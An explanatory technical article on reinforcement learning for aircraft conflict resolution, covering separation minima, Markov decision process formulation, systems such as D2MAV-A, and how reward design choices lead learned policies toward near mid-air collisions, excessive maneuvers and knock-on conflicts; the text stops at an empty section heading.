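# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning for aircraft conflict resolution

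## Aircraft separation and how a policy learns it

Aircraft conflict resolution means changing a flight's speed, heading or altitude so that it does not come too close to another flight. In controlled airspace, human air traffic controllers make most of these decisions. Reinforcement learning can train software to do the same job. A program steers simulated aircraft, receives a numerical score after each decision, and adjusts itself over thousands of simulated flights until its scores rise. The result is a policy, a rule that takes what an aircraft observes and returns an action. Because a policy can earn a good score in ways that no pilot or controller would accept, safety-constrained reinforcement learning adds separate limits on unsafe outcomes.

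### Three layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides conflict management into three layers in a 2003 draft operating concept. Strategic conflict management happens mostly before departure. Planners organize the airspace, balance demand against capacity and sequence the traffic, so that fewer flights need separating later. Separation provision, or tactical separation, keeps aircraft at least the required minimum apart in flight. It is a repeated cycle of detecting a conflict from current positions and predicted trajectories, working out a solution, passing it to the aircraft and monitoring the result. Collision avoidance activates only when separation has failed.

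Airliners have a collision avoidance device in the cockpit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), covers the established system, TCAS II, and its successor, ACAS Xa. Both interrogate the transponders of nearby aircraft and instruct the crew to climb, descend or level off, but never to turn. TCAS II issues these instructions between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. ACAS Xa uses an estimate of collision risk instead of fixed time thresholds, combining a precomputed table with onboard calculations. In a 2020 proposal, ICAO reported simulations in which ACAS Xa lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 percent, with fewer unnecessary alerts. Another variant, ACAS Xr, is for helicopters and electric vertical-takeoff aircraft and was still being designed when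 Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2023) described it.

Learned conflict resolution mostly belongs to tactical separation, when there are still minutes to act. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025), a NASA memorandum, describes a sequence for drone traffic in which tactical separation assurance starts three minutes before a projected near mid-air collision. A "detect and avoid" function handles conflicts that remain, or first appear, in the last minute, and onboard collision avoidance is the final protection.

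Under ICAO's concept, the safety calculation for separation provision must not count the collision avoidance system (ACAS). A policy that relies on ACAS to resolve difficult encounters has therefore failed at separation provision, even if no aircraft collide.

### What counts as too close

The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) between en-route aircraft below flight level 600, roughly 60,000 feet, and 10 nautical miles at or above that level. It permits 3 nautical miles up to flight level 230 in designated areas with good enough surveillance. Around airports, the minimum is usually 3 or 5 nautical miles, depending on the radar and the aircraft's distance from it.

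These distances apply only when the aircraft lack vertical separation, so two airliners can cross with one directly above the other and still be properly separated. Airservices Australia's *separation standards* give the usual vertical minimum as 1,000 feet (305 m) up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, except where reduced minima apply. The FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* sets the reduced minimum at 1,000 feet between flight levels 290 and 410 for eligible aircraft.

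A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically of each other at the same moment. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) traces these numbers to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. They were based mainly on the size of the aircraft that would carry the system, with some rounding to suit the altimeters. Researchers count NMACs because collisions are too rare to give usable statistics, and because many simulations treat an aircraft as a point with no physical size. For manned aircraft, they usually assume at least ten NMACs for every collision.

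A crossing encounter shows how the terms differ. Two jets are flying at the same altitude on routes that cross at right angles, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The first is 40 miles from the crossing point and the second is 44 miles away, so the second will get there 30 seconds later. If neither maneuvers, they will be about 2.8 miles (4/√2) apart at their closest.

Five minutes out, the jets are still almost 60 miles apart, but they are already in conflict, meaning that a loss of separation is predicted. The loss of separation begins when the distance between them drops below 5 miles, about seven seconds before the first jet reaches the crossing, and lasts about 44 seconds. No NMAC occurs, because their closest distance, 2.8 miles, is more than thirty times the NMAC distance. For an NMAC on these routes, the jets would have to reach the crossing within 0.9 seconds of each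 other and be less than 100 feet apart in altitude.

A count of separation losses doesn't show how close the aircraft came, since a pass at 4.9 miles and a pass at 400 feet each add one to the total. The terminology is also confusing, because some papers use "conflict" to mean the loss itself. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) uses the word this way, with a threshold of 3 nautical miles.

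### En-route sectors and city airspace

A jet cannot stop and wait at a crossing, so speed control has to start early. In the encounter above, slowing the second jet by about 35 knots when the first is five minutes from the crossing restores 5 miles of separation, ignoring the time it takes to decelerate. If nobody acts until the first jet is two minutes away, the second has to slow by about 75 knots, and an airliner in cruise may not be able to slow down that much.

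How often position data arrive also matters. According to the FAA's *Benefits* page on ADS-B, its newer surveillance system, radars take 5 to 12 seconds to update a position. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, a copy of the FAA's manual for pilots, gives 12 seconds per rotation for one family of en-route radars. Each jet in the example covers 1.6 miles in that time. With ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts its own position about once a second. The FAA's *ADS-B Air Traffic Control (ATC) Applications* calls it the preferred method of surveillance nationwide. A policy designed today therefore need not be limited to the 12-second updates of older radar.

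Urban airspace poses a different problem, and air taxi traffic there is still largely planned. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2024) models air taxis over New York City. The aircraft fly along existing helicopter routes between 29 landing sites at 5 to 65 knots, with up to about 200 in operation at once. Five lanes are stacked 300 feet apart, from 400 to 1,600 feet. The simulation shifts each aircraft's starting altitude by up to 100 feet either way, so two aircraft in neighboring lanes can start with only 100 feet of vertical separation, which is the vertical limit of the near mid-air collision (NMAC) volume.

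Five-mile spacing is unworkable for traffic like this, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement. The New York study based its main penalty on the standard NMAC dimensions. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas and set the NMAC threshold at 100 meters, with an outer "well clear" boundary at 500 meters. Weinert and colleagues argue that the standard volume is too large for small drones, many of which have wingspans of 15 feet or less, and so overstates their collision risk. Comparing NMAC counts across urban studies therefore means little without checking how each study defined an NMAC.

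### One aircraft as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the task to be expressed as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. To illustrate them, suppose the second jet in the crossing encounter chooses every 12 seconds whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

- The **state**, *s*, is the information available at the moment of choice. Here it includes the jet's speed, its distance from the crossing and the same facts about the other jet.
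- The **action**, *a*, is one of the three speed commands.
- The **transition**, *T(s′ | s, a)*, is the probability of arriving in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Wind and the other jet's behavior both enter into it. The learning program usually has no formula for *T* and has to rely on a simulator to produce the next state.
- The **reward**, *R(s, a)*, is the score for the step. A simple version gives −1 for a step spent below the required separation and −0.001 for any change of speed.
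- The **discount**, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

A policy, *π*, maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its quality depends on the return, the discounted sum of future rewards. The state-value function *V^π(s)* is the expected return from state *s* when the jet follows *π*. The action-value function *Q^π(s, a)* is the expected return when the jet takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows *π*.

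Suppose *π* is to hold speed, and holding leads to a single −1 penalty 25 steps (five minutes) ahead. With a discount of 0.99, *Q*(hold) is −0.99²⁵, or about −0.78. If slowing down once now prevents the loss of separation, *Q*(slow down) is −0.001, so slowing down is much better. With a discount of 0.9, *Q*(hold) is only about −0.07. Slowing down is still better, but a modest penalty for maneuvering would reverse the choice.

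The best possible values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, *Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]*, where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best next action. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest *Q* in the current state. If *Q* is correct, this choice accounts for future rewards as well as the immediate one.

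Some algorithms learn *Q* and act on it. Yarramreddy and colleagues trained one to change the heading of a drone in two-aircraft encounters. In preliminary results from 150 encounter geometries and 50 passes of training, it resolved a growing share of encounters. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Brittain, Yang and Wei used in 2020, has a neural network output a probability for each action. After a batch of simulated flights, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. It also removes the incentive to change any of these probabilities by more than a set ratio in one update, 20 percent in their case, so that one unusual batch does not ruin the policy.

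Either way, the reward specifies what to achieve and leaves open how, which is where unsafe incentives get in.

### Many aircraft, one shared policy

When both jets can choose their speeds, the right action for each depends on what the other does, which makes the task a multi-agent problem. If both slow to 440 knots together, the second is still 4 miles further from the crossing than the first, and their closest approach is still 2.8 miles. If the first slows while the second speeds up, they may arrive at the crossing together.

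Learning also gets harder when both jets are learning at once. Each jet is part of the other's environment, so that environment changes whenever the other jet's policy is updated, and a policy that worked before the update may fail after it. Brittain, Yang and Wei give this instability as the reason training each agent on its own often fails.

Their remedy, which many later studies also use, is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, one program collects the experience of every aircraft and uses it to update a single network. In flight, each aircraft runs its own copy of that network on its own inputs, and no central computer assigns the maneuvers. The copies are identical but can act differently because their inputs differ. For example, one jet is 40 miles from the crossing and the other is 44. All aircraft have the same reward function, and when two of them lose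 separation, both receive the penalty.

This arrangement assumes that each aircraft knows the positions and movements of the others, for instance through ADS-B, and that all of them run the same policy. The second assumption is doubtful over a city, where competing companies do not want to share their software. Sharifi and colleagues therefore trained two delivery fleets separately, with a shared policy inside each fleet and none between them. The fleets settled into behavior that maintained safe separation, but the outcome was not always fair, because it tended to favor the fleet with the stronger equipment and performance.

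### From the first speed-advisory agents to D2MAV-A

Automated conflict resolution predates the use of reinforcement learning for it. At NASA, Heinz Erzberger and colleagues built the Autoresolver, which computes candidate trajectories one at a time until one meets every condition. Marc Brittain and Peng Wei applied reinforcement learning to the problem in 2018, with an agent that reduced conflicts and delays for aircraft flying to timed waypoints. Brittain and colleagues describe that work as the first use of reinforcement learning for tactical air traffic control.

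In 2019 Brittain and Wei made each aircraft an agent that controlled its own speed. A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so this version could consider only a fixed number of the closest intruders. The next version, D2MAV, could process any number of intruders one at a time, but in an order that had to be chosen by hand, from the furthest to the nearest. D2MAV-A, the 2020 system, replaced this with an attention network. It scores each intruder against the ownship's state, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the intruders' data. The result has the same length for any number of intruders, and training determines how the network weights them.

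All this work used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology that models the speed limits of each aircraft type. BlueSky was not designed for reinforcement learning. Training the earlier agents for 100,000 episodes, or simulated runs, took five to eight days, while training D2MAV-A with 30 copies of BlueSky running in parallel took three to five hours. BlueSky is still widely used, and the Dallas drone simulations also ran in it.

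The test of D2MAV-A used three en-route sectors with crossing routes and 30 Airbus A320s per episode. A new aircraft entered each route every three to six minutes. The aircraft could change only their speed, and the researchers limited the number of instructions by allowing changes every 12 seconds. The score was the number of aircraft, out of 30, that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another. Over 200 test episodes, D2MAV-A averaged 30 in two sectors and 29.99 in the third, where the mean and spread are consistent with two aircraft getting too close in a single episode. Random actions scored between 10 and 18.

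These results are good but narrow. Even 200 episodes without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in seventy episodes. Performance also did not drop when the number of aircraft rose from 10 to 100, but the gaps between arrivals stayed the same, so the stream of traffic became longer without becoming denser.

Between 3 and 10 miles from the nearest aircraft, the reward is meant to be a small penalty that shrinks with distance, but the published formula is −0.1 plus 0.05 times the distance in miles. This is positive over the whole range, so it would reward an aircraft for staying near another. A slope of 0.01 would give the intended penalty, and a misprint is the most likely explanation.

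The part of D2MAV-A's reward with the clearest effect was a penalty of 0.001 for each change of speed, which D2MAV's reward lacked. In the first sector, D2MAV's commands were to slow down 59 percent of the time, speed up 39 percent, and hold speed only 1 percent. D2MAV-A held speed in 92 percent of its decisions. The two were almost level on separation, at 29.95 and 29.99 aircraft out of 30, so the separation score did not reflect D2MAV's speed changes at nearly every step.

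## How minimizing conflicts alone produces near mid-air collisions and abnormal maneuvers

Greed is one explanation for behavior like D2MAV's constant speed changes. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that "greedy" solution-seeking can lead to abnormal maneuvers and NMACs, and that other researchers try to suppress both with safety constraints or reward shaping (extra reward terms that steer learning). They make this claim in their literature review and support it with five citations but no experiment of their own. The explanation is plausible, but "greedy" has at least three meanings here, which lead to different failures.

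### Three meanings of "greedy"

So far, "greedy policy" has been used in its narrowest sense, to mean one that takes the action with the highest score. Such a policy is harmless if the scores are right. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a table of scores for two-aircraft encounters. The ownship looks up its current state in the table and takes the top-scored action. Li and colleagues' own agent also takes the top-scored of 27 combinations of heading, speed and flight level, so they presumably mean something else by greed.

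A low discount factor can also make a policy greedy, in the sense of short-sighted. In the crossing encounter, a factor of 0.9 reduced a penalty of 1 five minutes in the future to about 0.07. Training with this factor provides little incentive to act early, so aircraft tend to fly straight at first and maneuver hard at the end.

Finally, a policy can be greedy by favoring one aircraft, or one measure, at the expense of everything else. *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022) gives all aircraft a shared reward because earlier researchers had used one to prevent "selfish policies". A policy can optimize for long-term reward with perfectly accurate scores and still be greedy in this sense. Minimizing conflicts alone is an example because the conflict count doesn't measure how close the aircraft came or how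 they flew.

### A penalty is a price

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, used D2MAV-A as their baseline and published its reward in general form. For each choice among the three speed commands, an aircraft receives *R(s) + R(a)*. With *d* as the distance to the nearest intruder in nautical miles, the two parts are:

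- *R(s)* = −1 if *d* is below 3
- *R(s)* = −α + δ*d* if *d* is at least 3 but below 10
- *R(s)* = 0 if *d* is 10 or more
- *R(a)* = 0 for holding speed, and −ψ for any change of speed

The constants α and δ keep the middle band between −1 and 0. Guo and colleagues give no value for ψ, the penalty for a speed change. In D2MAV-A, it was 0.001.

Suppose that ψ is 0.01, that only one decision remains, and that the middle band does not apply. The probability of losing separation is *p* if the aircraft holds its speed and *q* if it changes speed. The expected rewards are −*p* and −*q* − 0.01, so changing speed earns a higher reward only if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. A speed change that cuts the risk from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent would therefore earn less than holding speed. Over 10,000 such encounters, a policy that maximizes this reward would avoid 10,000 speed changes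 but produce an average of 90 losses of separation that those changes would have prevented.

Discounting discourages early action even further. If the loss of separation is 25 steps away and the discount is 0.99, a maneuver has to cut the risk by about 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a discount of 0.9, it has to cut the risk by 14 points. An aircraft that slows down and later returns to its original speed also incurs the penalty ψ twice. In the resulting trajectories, both aircraft hold their speed while the risk is still small and easy to remove, and they correct late or not at all.

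Lowering ψ to 0.001 reduces the threshold to a tenth of a percentage point, and setting ψ to zero removes it. Maneuvers then carry no penalty, which causes the opposite problem.

### The same penalty for a near miss and a near collision

The penalty in this reward is the same at any distance below 3 miles, so a pass at 2.9 miles is penalized as much as a near mid-air collision. The aircraft's run ends as soon as it loses separation, so getting closer adds no further penalty.

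When a loss of separation is unavoidable, this reward can favor a near mid-air collision (NMAC) over a wider miss. For example, two jets are at the same altitude, 3.2 miles apart on crossing routes, and will come within 3 miles whatever they do. If the ownship holds its speed, they will pass 400 feet apart, which is an NMAC. If it slows slightly, they will pass 1,000 feet apart. Holding speed earns −1 and slowing down earns −1.01, so the policy with the highest reward holds speed and causes the NMAC.

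Ending the run at 3 miles also means that the training data contain no examples of an aircraft recovering from a separation of 2 miles or 1 mile. If the aircraft keep flying after a loss of separation, as real ones do, the policy's commands at those distances are extrapolations. The test score doesn't count NMACs either.

Some later rewards are different. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) uses a reward designed for air taxis and similar aircraft. After a loss of separation, the penalty grows as the nearest intruder approaches the 500-foot NMAC boundary, and an NMAC brings a penalty of 100. The paper's best model had almost no NMACs, but the experiments compared neural network designs, not rewards, so they don't show how much the graded penalty contributed.

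### How far aircraft travel between decisions

Guo and colleagues chose 12-second decisions to match the updates of en-route radar. In that time, two jets flying head-on at a combined 800 knots get 2.7 miles closer. If they are 5.1 miles apart at one decision, they still satisfy the usual en-route minimum, but at the next they are 2.4 miles apart. If they start 3.1 miles apart, just outside the flat penalty, they are 0.4 miles apart at the next decision and meet two seconds later. The NMAC lasts about 0.7 seconds and will usually begin and end between decisions.

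Head-on encounters therefore need action much earlier. If both jets fly at 400 knots and only one turns, by 30 degrees, it must turn when they are about 19 miles apart to keep 5 miles of separation, ignoring the time spent turning. That is about seven decisions before the closest approach. Speed control cannot resolve a true head-on encounter, because it changes only the time at which the aircraft meet.

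Li and colleagues use 30-second steps, with intruders flying at 800 km/h. If the controlled aircraft flies head-on toward an intruder at the same speed, the two close 13.3 km per step, more than the study's 10 km separation minimum. Starting 10.1 km apart, they can pass each other and be 3.2 km apart by the next decision. The study counts a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when aircraft come within 0.2 km, and its simulator updates positions once per step. If it also checks distances only then, it will register only about 3 percent of exact head-on NMACs. The study's main safety result is a reduction of about 59 percent in NMACs compared with the next-best method in dense traffic. That comparison might still be fair, since the simulator would miss NMACs for all the methods, but the absolute rates would be too low.

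### When maneuvers cost nothing

If the reward counts only losses of separation, every way of avoiding them earns the same reward. One gentle, early turn earns 0, and so do thirty turns that alternate between left and right, as long as the aircraft stay separated. The training algorithm and chance determine which pattern emerges. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm several of these studies use, even adds a bonus for varied actions during training to encourage exploration.

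Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Prioritizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Control*, measured how often such policies turn. They simulated a square sector 120 miles across, with all aircraft at one altitude and a minimum separation of 5 miles. Each aircraft could turn by up to 22.5 degrees at each five-second step. They tested the policies on 1,000 scenarios with 10 aircraft, 1,000 with 15 and 1,000 with 20. The two policies with no limit on the number of turns and no fixed penalty for making one averaged 93 to 100 turns of at least one degree per aircraft per episode. An episode lasted about 200 steps, so each aircraft turned roughly every ten seconds.

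These two policies also had the fewest losses of separation of all those tested. Ranking by separation alone would therefore have put them first, even though no controller could read out their instructions over the radio. When the researchers added a fixed penalty for each turn and ignored turns of less than one degree, the number of turns fell to between 19 and 24 per aircraft, and a filter that executed at most one aircraft's turn per step cut it to about two. This is fairly direct evidence that policies maneuver repeatedly when turns carry no penalty. The study did not count NMACs, so it provides no evidence about them.

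Steep maneuvers can cause an NMAC more directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for likely failures of an airborne collision avoidance system. In some of the encounters it found, two aircraft flying level at different altitudes were about to pass when one suddenly accelerated vertically toward the other. The system had too little time to resolve the conflict, given the pilots' response delays and the limits of the aircraft. The stress test produced these maneuvers, not a learned resolver. But if a resolver's reward doesn't penalize steep climbs, training discourages them only when they lead to a loss of separation during training.

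### Errors in the top score

Because learned scores are never exact, always taking the highest one favors actions whose scores are too high. Having more maneuvers to choose from gives the policy more ways to escape a conflict, but also more chances to pick an overrated one. Suppose all 27 actions in Li and colleagues' study are equally good in some situation, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will then be too high by about 0.10 on average. With only three actions, as in Guo and colleagues' sectors, it will be too high by about 0.04.

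The errors are likely to be largest in situations that seldom occur in training, and close encounters become rarer as a policy improves. The policy can then command a sudden climb or turn in an unusual encounter where a smaller maneuver would have worked. It can also reverse its commands when two actions have nearly equal scores, because a small change in the intruder's position can switch the command from one to the other and back.

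Overrated actions may explain a result from Badea and colleagues. When intruders were very close, their policy commanded strong acceleration in some positions and strong deceleration in adjacent ones. They could explain the acceleration as an attempt to get away quickly, but not the deceleration. Their plots average over many encounters, so overrated actions are only one possible cause. Li and colleagues guard against overrating by training two networks to score the actions and using the lower score. This reduces the bias but cannot correct an error that both networks share.

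### Knock-on conflicts

An avoidance maneuver takes an aircraft off its planned path, so it usually flies further and occupies more airspace. In *Enabling Safe and Efficient Separation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) describe how this can become a domino effect, in which detours lead to new conflicts that require more detours. In a trajectory plot, one aircraft turns away from a second and into the path of a third, which must also turn.

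Researchers use the domino effect parameter to measure how conflict resolution changes the number of conflicts. It is the change in the number of conflicts when resolution is switched on, divided by the number when it is off. If a scenario has 1,000 conflicts when no aircraft maneuver and 1,300 when they all do, the parameter is 0.3. A policy can therefore resolve nearly every conflict it encounters while creating many of them.

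A selfish reward makes this more likely. In Guo and colleagues' reward, only the aircraft that lose separation receive the penalty. If one aircraft's speed change makes two others lose separation, the first aircraft receives no penalty beyond ψ. A shared reward would penalize it too, but Badea and colleagues point out that when every aircraft receives the sum of everyone's rewards, the training algorithm has difficulty identifying which action was responsible.

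### The Delft comparison with a geometric method

*Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, Delft University of Technology, 2022) tested a policy whose reward was based only on losses of separation. It compared the policy with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric method that involves no learning. MVP predicts where two aircraft will be at their closest approach. If they will be too close, it finds the shortest displacement that takes the ownship out of the intruder's protected zone, divides it by the time remaining, and adds the result to the ownship's velocity. With several intruders, it adds up the displacements. Two aircraft that both use MVP move apart in opposite directions without needing to communicate.

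Ribeiro and colleagues simulated drone traffic over 144 square nautical miles, with a separation standard of 50 meters horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They trained the policy with about 576 drones in the air at once, or four per square nautical mile, and tested it with 288, 576 and 863, using nine 30-minute traffic scenarios. Every second, the policy could turn a drone by up to 15 degrees and change its speed by up to 5 meters per second. A second version also controlled vertical speed. Each drone's inputs covered only its four nearest neighbors. The reward was −1 for every loss of separation anywhere in the airspace during the last second.

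During training, the version without altitude control resolved 99.7 percent of conflicts but had more conflicts and more losses of separation than MVP in the same scenarios. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to its larger deviations, which led to secondary conflicts, while MVP's shortest way out used less airspace. The policy also developed habits that the reward did not penalize. It often slowed drones down, since flight time was not part of the reward, and tended to turn them right regardless of where the intruders were. The version with altitude control tended to turn them left, which suggests that the direction arose by chance during training, though a common direction does help two drones coordinate.

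The learned policy compared better with MVP in testing than in training. Without altitude control, it had fewer losses of separation than MVP at the lowest density and about as many at the density it was trained on, but its performance deteriorated at the highest. The difference in the domino effect parameter was negligible, so the extra knock-on conflicts seen in training did not carry over. With altitude control, the policy caused fewer knock-on conflicts than MVP because it spread the drones above and below the layer where they had all started. The drones also flew shorter paths than with MVP, but their flights took slightly longer.

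Two features of this experiment complicate the argument that greed is to blame. The drones shared a reward, so selfish behavior cannot explain the knock-on conflicts in training. The penalty for a loss of separation was also the same at 49 meters as at 5. Yet the average severity, measured by how deeply one drone entered another's protected zone, was about the same as with MVP or lower. Unlike in Guo and colleagues' sectors, however, a loss of separation did not end the run, and a longer one brought a larger total penalty, so the drones still had a reason to move apart.

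Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the flat penalty had a different effect, encouraging wide turns even into other traffic, because it was the same for clipping the edge of a protected zone as for nearly hitting the drone inside it. They suggest a smaller penalty for minor losses of separation but did not test one. Ribeiro (2023) concluded in her dissertation, *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, that learned methods could not yet outperform geometric ones at resolving conflicts directly.

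A learned policy can limit knock-on conflicts even when its reward leaves them out. Groot and colleagues report earlier simulations in which aircraft climbed or descended between crowded layers. The reward covered only intrusions on other aircraft and safe arrival at the target layer, but two of the four learned policies limited the increase in conflicts.

### Greed, density or unfamiliar traffic

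None of these studies shows that greedy conflict minimization causes near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because none varies only the look-ahead or one part of the reward while keeping the traffic, network and training the same. Nilsson and colleagues come closest, but they examine repeated turns rather than NMACs. The other mechanisms are derived from the reward formulas and aircraft speed, and how many NMACs each causes has not been measured.

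Traffic density is a serious rival explanation. Badea and colleagues trained a policy on 10 aircraft flying at 400 to 500 knots, with a 5-mile separation minimum. It averaged 0.52 losses of separation per episode with 10 aircraft and 7.22 with 20, about fourteen times as many. The reward and the policy were the same in both tests, so a greedy policy alone cannot explain the increase. Some of the increase comes from the larger number of aircraft pairs, which rises from 45 to 190, but if losses rose in proportion to pairs, there would be about 2.2 per episode with 20 aircraft.

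Much of the remainder probably comes from unfamiliar traffic. A policy trained on 20 aircraft averaged only 1.48 losses of separation when tested with 20. The comparison is imperfect because this policy could also move aircraft to a second altitude, though it rarely did. Guo and colleagues' baseline showed a similar weakness in a sector it had not been trained on. Over 50 runs, an average of 28 aircraft got through without a loss of separation in light traffic, but fewer than 19 did in heavy traffic.

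Limited information may also contribute. With 863 drones in the air, a policy whose inputs cover only the four nearest can turn a drone into the path of a fifth, even if its reward is sound. Avoiding one conflict can also cause another under geometric methods, which don't use a reward. According to Ribeiro, successive avoidance maneuvers in dense traffic make intruders' movements harder to predict and each new maneuver less effective.

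These explanations can also reinforce one another. In light traffic, a policy trained with a fixed penalty per loss of separation may almost never reach the point where a loss is unavoidable. In Badea and colleagues' tests, which also used a fixed penalty, most losses were shallow, with the aircraft still 4 to 5 miles apart. Crowded airspace leaves fewer ways to avoid a loss, so more encounters reach the point where the reward no longer favors a wide miss over a narrow one.

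## Writing the reward

A flat penalty for losing separation is one way to score a flight. The designer also decides which other events count, how quickly a penalty grows as aircraft get closer, how much to penalize a maneuver, which aircraft to penalize, and how large each value is. According to *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019), finding a formal procedure for choosing a reward is an open research problem, and designers generally try to keep the function simple.

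### Which events to penalize

The sparsest rewards score only the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained an aircraft to avoid a single intruder that does not react. The aircraft loses 100 points for coming within 1,000 meters of the intruder, loses 10 for staying clear but failing to rejoin its original route, and earns 100 for staying clear and rejoining it. After about a million training episodes, the policy succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the intruder was already too close at the start.

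These three numbers can favor a risky maneuver over a safe one. Suppose an aircraft can either stay out of the way and receive −10, or try to rejoin its route, with probability *p* of success and a separation violation otherwise. Trying has an expected reward of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is better than −10 whenever *p* is above 0.45. A policy that maximizes this reward would accept up to a 55 percent chance of violating separation to get back on route. The experiment does not show that the trained policy took such risks, but a designer can find them before training starts.

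Li and colleagues penalize near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and losses of separation separately. For an intruder on the same flight level, the penalty is 0.5 within 10 km and 1 within 0.2 km. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. A pass at 9 km therefore receives the same penalty as one at 300 meters. Of the two events, only an NMAC ends the run.

Ending the run at an NMAC can cancel out the penalty for it, because the aircraft avoids any later penalties. The paper's formulas also subtract the squared distance from the goal at every step, but its list of experimental settings omits this step penalty. The reported scores suggest that it did apply. In light traffic, every flight reached its goal, in 258 steps on average, which would give a goal reward of about 0.7 under the listed settings. The reported average was −96, or roughly −0.4 per step. If so, an aircraft far from its goal would lose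 less by having an NMAC, which carries a penalty of 1 and ends the run, than by flying on. The trained policy did not exploit this to any significant extent, but the penalty for an event that ends the run should exceed whatever the aircraft could still lose by continuing.

### How the penalty grows with proximity

The reward in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a penalty that keeps growing as two aircraft converge. With *ρ* as the distance to the intruder in meters and an NMAC threshold of 150 meters, it adds up four terms:

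- −*w*₁ exp(−(*ρ* − 150)/150), for being close
- −*w*₂ (turn rate)², for turning
- −*w*₃ if *ρ* is 150 or less, for an NMAC
- −*w*₄ if the system issues any advisory

The paper gives no values for the weights, but the shape of the first term doesn't depend on them. The term is 0.003*w*₁ at the 1,000-meter limit of the sensors, 0.37*w*₁ at 300 meters and *w*₁ at 150 meters. It keeps growing inside the NMAC boundary, so unlike a flat penalty, it is larger for worse violations. The penalty at 50 meters is nearly twice the penalty at 140 meters.

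Brittain and colleagues used a penalty that falls linearly with distance in their New York air taxi study. An NMAC gives a reward of −1. Outside the NMAC boundary, the reward is −0.1 + 0.0001*d*, where *d* is the distance to the nearest intruder, up to a limit of 3,280 feet. The formula almost certainly takes *d* in meters, because the penalty then reaches zero at 1,000 meters, which is 3,280 feet. If *d* were in feet, aircraft would receive a positive reward for having the nearest intruder between 1,000 and 3,280 feet away.

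Distance alone does not show whether two aircraft are converging or moving apart, so Aziz and Wei base the early part of their penalty on time. If the aircraft would lose separation within a look-ahead period *L* at their current courses and speeds, the penalty is proportional to (*L* − *T*)/*L*, where *T* is the time until the loss. It starts near zero and reaches its maximum when separation is lost, at which point a distance penalty is added.

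Most of these rewards consider only the nearest intruder. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (urban air mobility), instead add up all the traffic near an aircraft's altitude. A neighbor within 150 meters, the paper's separation minimum, counts as 1, and the count falls linearly to 0 at 2.5 km. The penalty is the total divided by 10, with a maximum of 1. Two neighbors 1,325 meters away therefore add as much to the penalty as one loss of separation. This encourages aircraft to spread out early but gives them no special reason to avoid the loss itself.

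### What a maneuver costs

Penalizing the square of the turn rate favors gentle turns. The dense-airspace method can turn an aircraft at 5 or 10 degrees per second. Turning 10 degrees in one second incurs a penalty of 100*w*₂, while taking two seconds incurs 50*w*₂. The separate penalty for advisories applies even to an instruction to maintain heading, so the total penalty is smallest when the method issues no advisory.

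In the New York study, the reward function subtracts 0.001 for each command to change speed, 0.01 for each command to climb or descend, and 0.001 for every four-second step, whatever the aircraft does. One climb command therefore carries the same penalty as ten speed changes or 40 seconds of flight. Brittain and colleagues report that most of the learned commands were to hold speed or altitude, and they attribute the share of "speed up" commands to the penalty per step.

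Murthy and colleagues penalize each climb by 0.05 more than the last and do not penalize descents. The penalty represents energy use, since they estimate that flying 500 feet higher adds about 5 percent to a trip's consumption. When they set the penalty's weight to zero, aircraft climbed an average of 10.6 levels on flights that lasted just under ten minutes.

### Individual and shared penalties

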